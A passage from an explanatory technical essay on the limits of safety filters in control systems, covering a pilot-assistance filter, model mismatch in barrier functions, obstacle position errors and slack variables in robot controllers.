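In the last row, the automation pushed in a helpful direction but far too hard, which made the aircraft unstable. Once the filter limited the push, it helped about as much as the filtered normal automation did. Reversed assistance still did some harm, because the filter only limits how far assistance can move the aircraft from the unassisted flight, whether that assistance is good or bad.

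For the same reason, the filter also limits useful assistance when nothing is wrong. It was active for more than half of the normal flight and removed over half of the improvement in tracking. Some of this was intentional. Uzun and Yildiz consider very low workload dangerous too, because a pilot with little to do may lose awareness of the situation. A larger η would let through more assistance, both good and bad, but they report only one setting, so their results don't show how much of each.

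The simulated pilot also matched the filter's model of the pilot exactly, which made the test easier than one with a real pilot, who gets tired, changes technique and reacts to the automation. The filter also has to know the target pitch, whereas a collision filter can work without knowing the pilot's goal.

A more basic problem is that the filter works only if the unassisted flight is safe. If the pilot is about to fly into a hillside, the model is too, and the filter would hold back the automation when it tried to pull up. Protecting the aircraft from both the pilot and the automation would require some way of deciding which of them is wrong.

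### What the guarantees need

A safety proof applies only to a robot that behaves as its equations describe. Suppose a weak battery has reduced the warehouse drone's braking from 4 metres per second squared to 3. A filter that still uses the old figure won't start braking until the drone is half a metre from the wall, and the drone will hit the wall at 1 metre per second.

Such a filter can fail without warning. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a test in which the filter's model no longer matched how the vehicle responded to commands. The filter still found solutions and intervened, but the lowest value of its barrier function fell from +0.29 to −0.05, which means the vehicle left the safe set.

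The usual remedy is a margin for error, such as the 3 millimetres allowed for the peg, but a margin reduces the space available for movement. If the peg's position could have been off by 7 millimetres, the controller would have had to treat the passage as closed, even though the peg fits.

The filter also needs the obstacles' positions. The quadruped's planner had no information about the ropes, so the operator had to avoid them. Even when an obstacle is detected, the position estimate can be wrong. Sambhus and colleagues found a typical mismatch of 1.7 degrees between two estimates of the robot's heading, enough to misplace an obstacle 5 metres away by 15 centimetres. Movement adds to the error in BarrierIK, which doesn't use obstacles' velocities. If its loop runs 90 times a second, a hand approaching at 1 metre per second gets 11 millimetres closer between calculations.

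Finally, there has to be a command that satisfies the constraint. Designers often add a slack variable, which allows a violation but penalises its square heavily, so that the solver always returns a command. This turns the hard constraint back into a penalty. In the speed-limit example, the weight of 1,000 that Sambhus and colleagues used for their slack would cut an excess of 3 units to about 0.003. A large weight therefore works well when the robot could obey the limit but the operator's command would exceed it. When the robot can't obey the limit, because it is already too close or the planner has too little authority, no weight can reduce the violation below the physical minimum.
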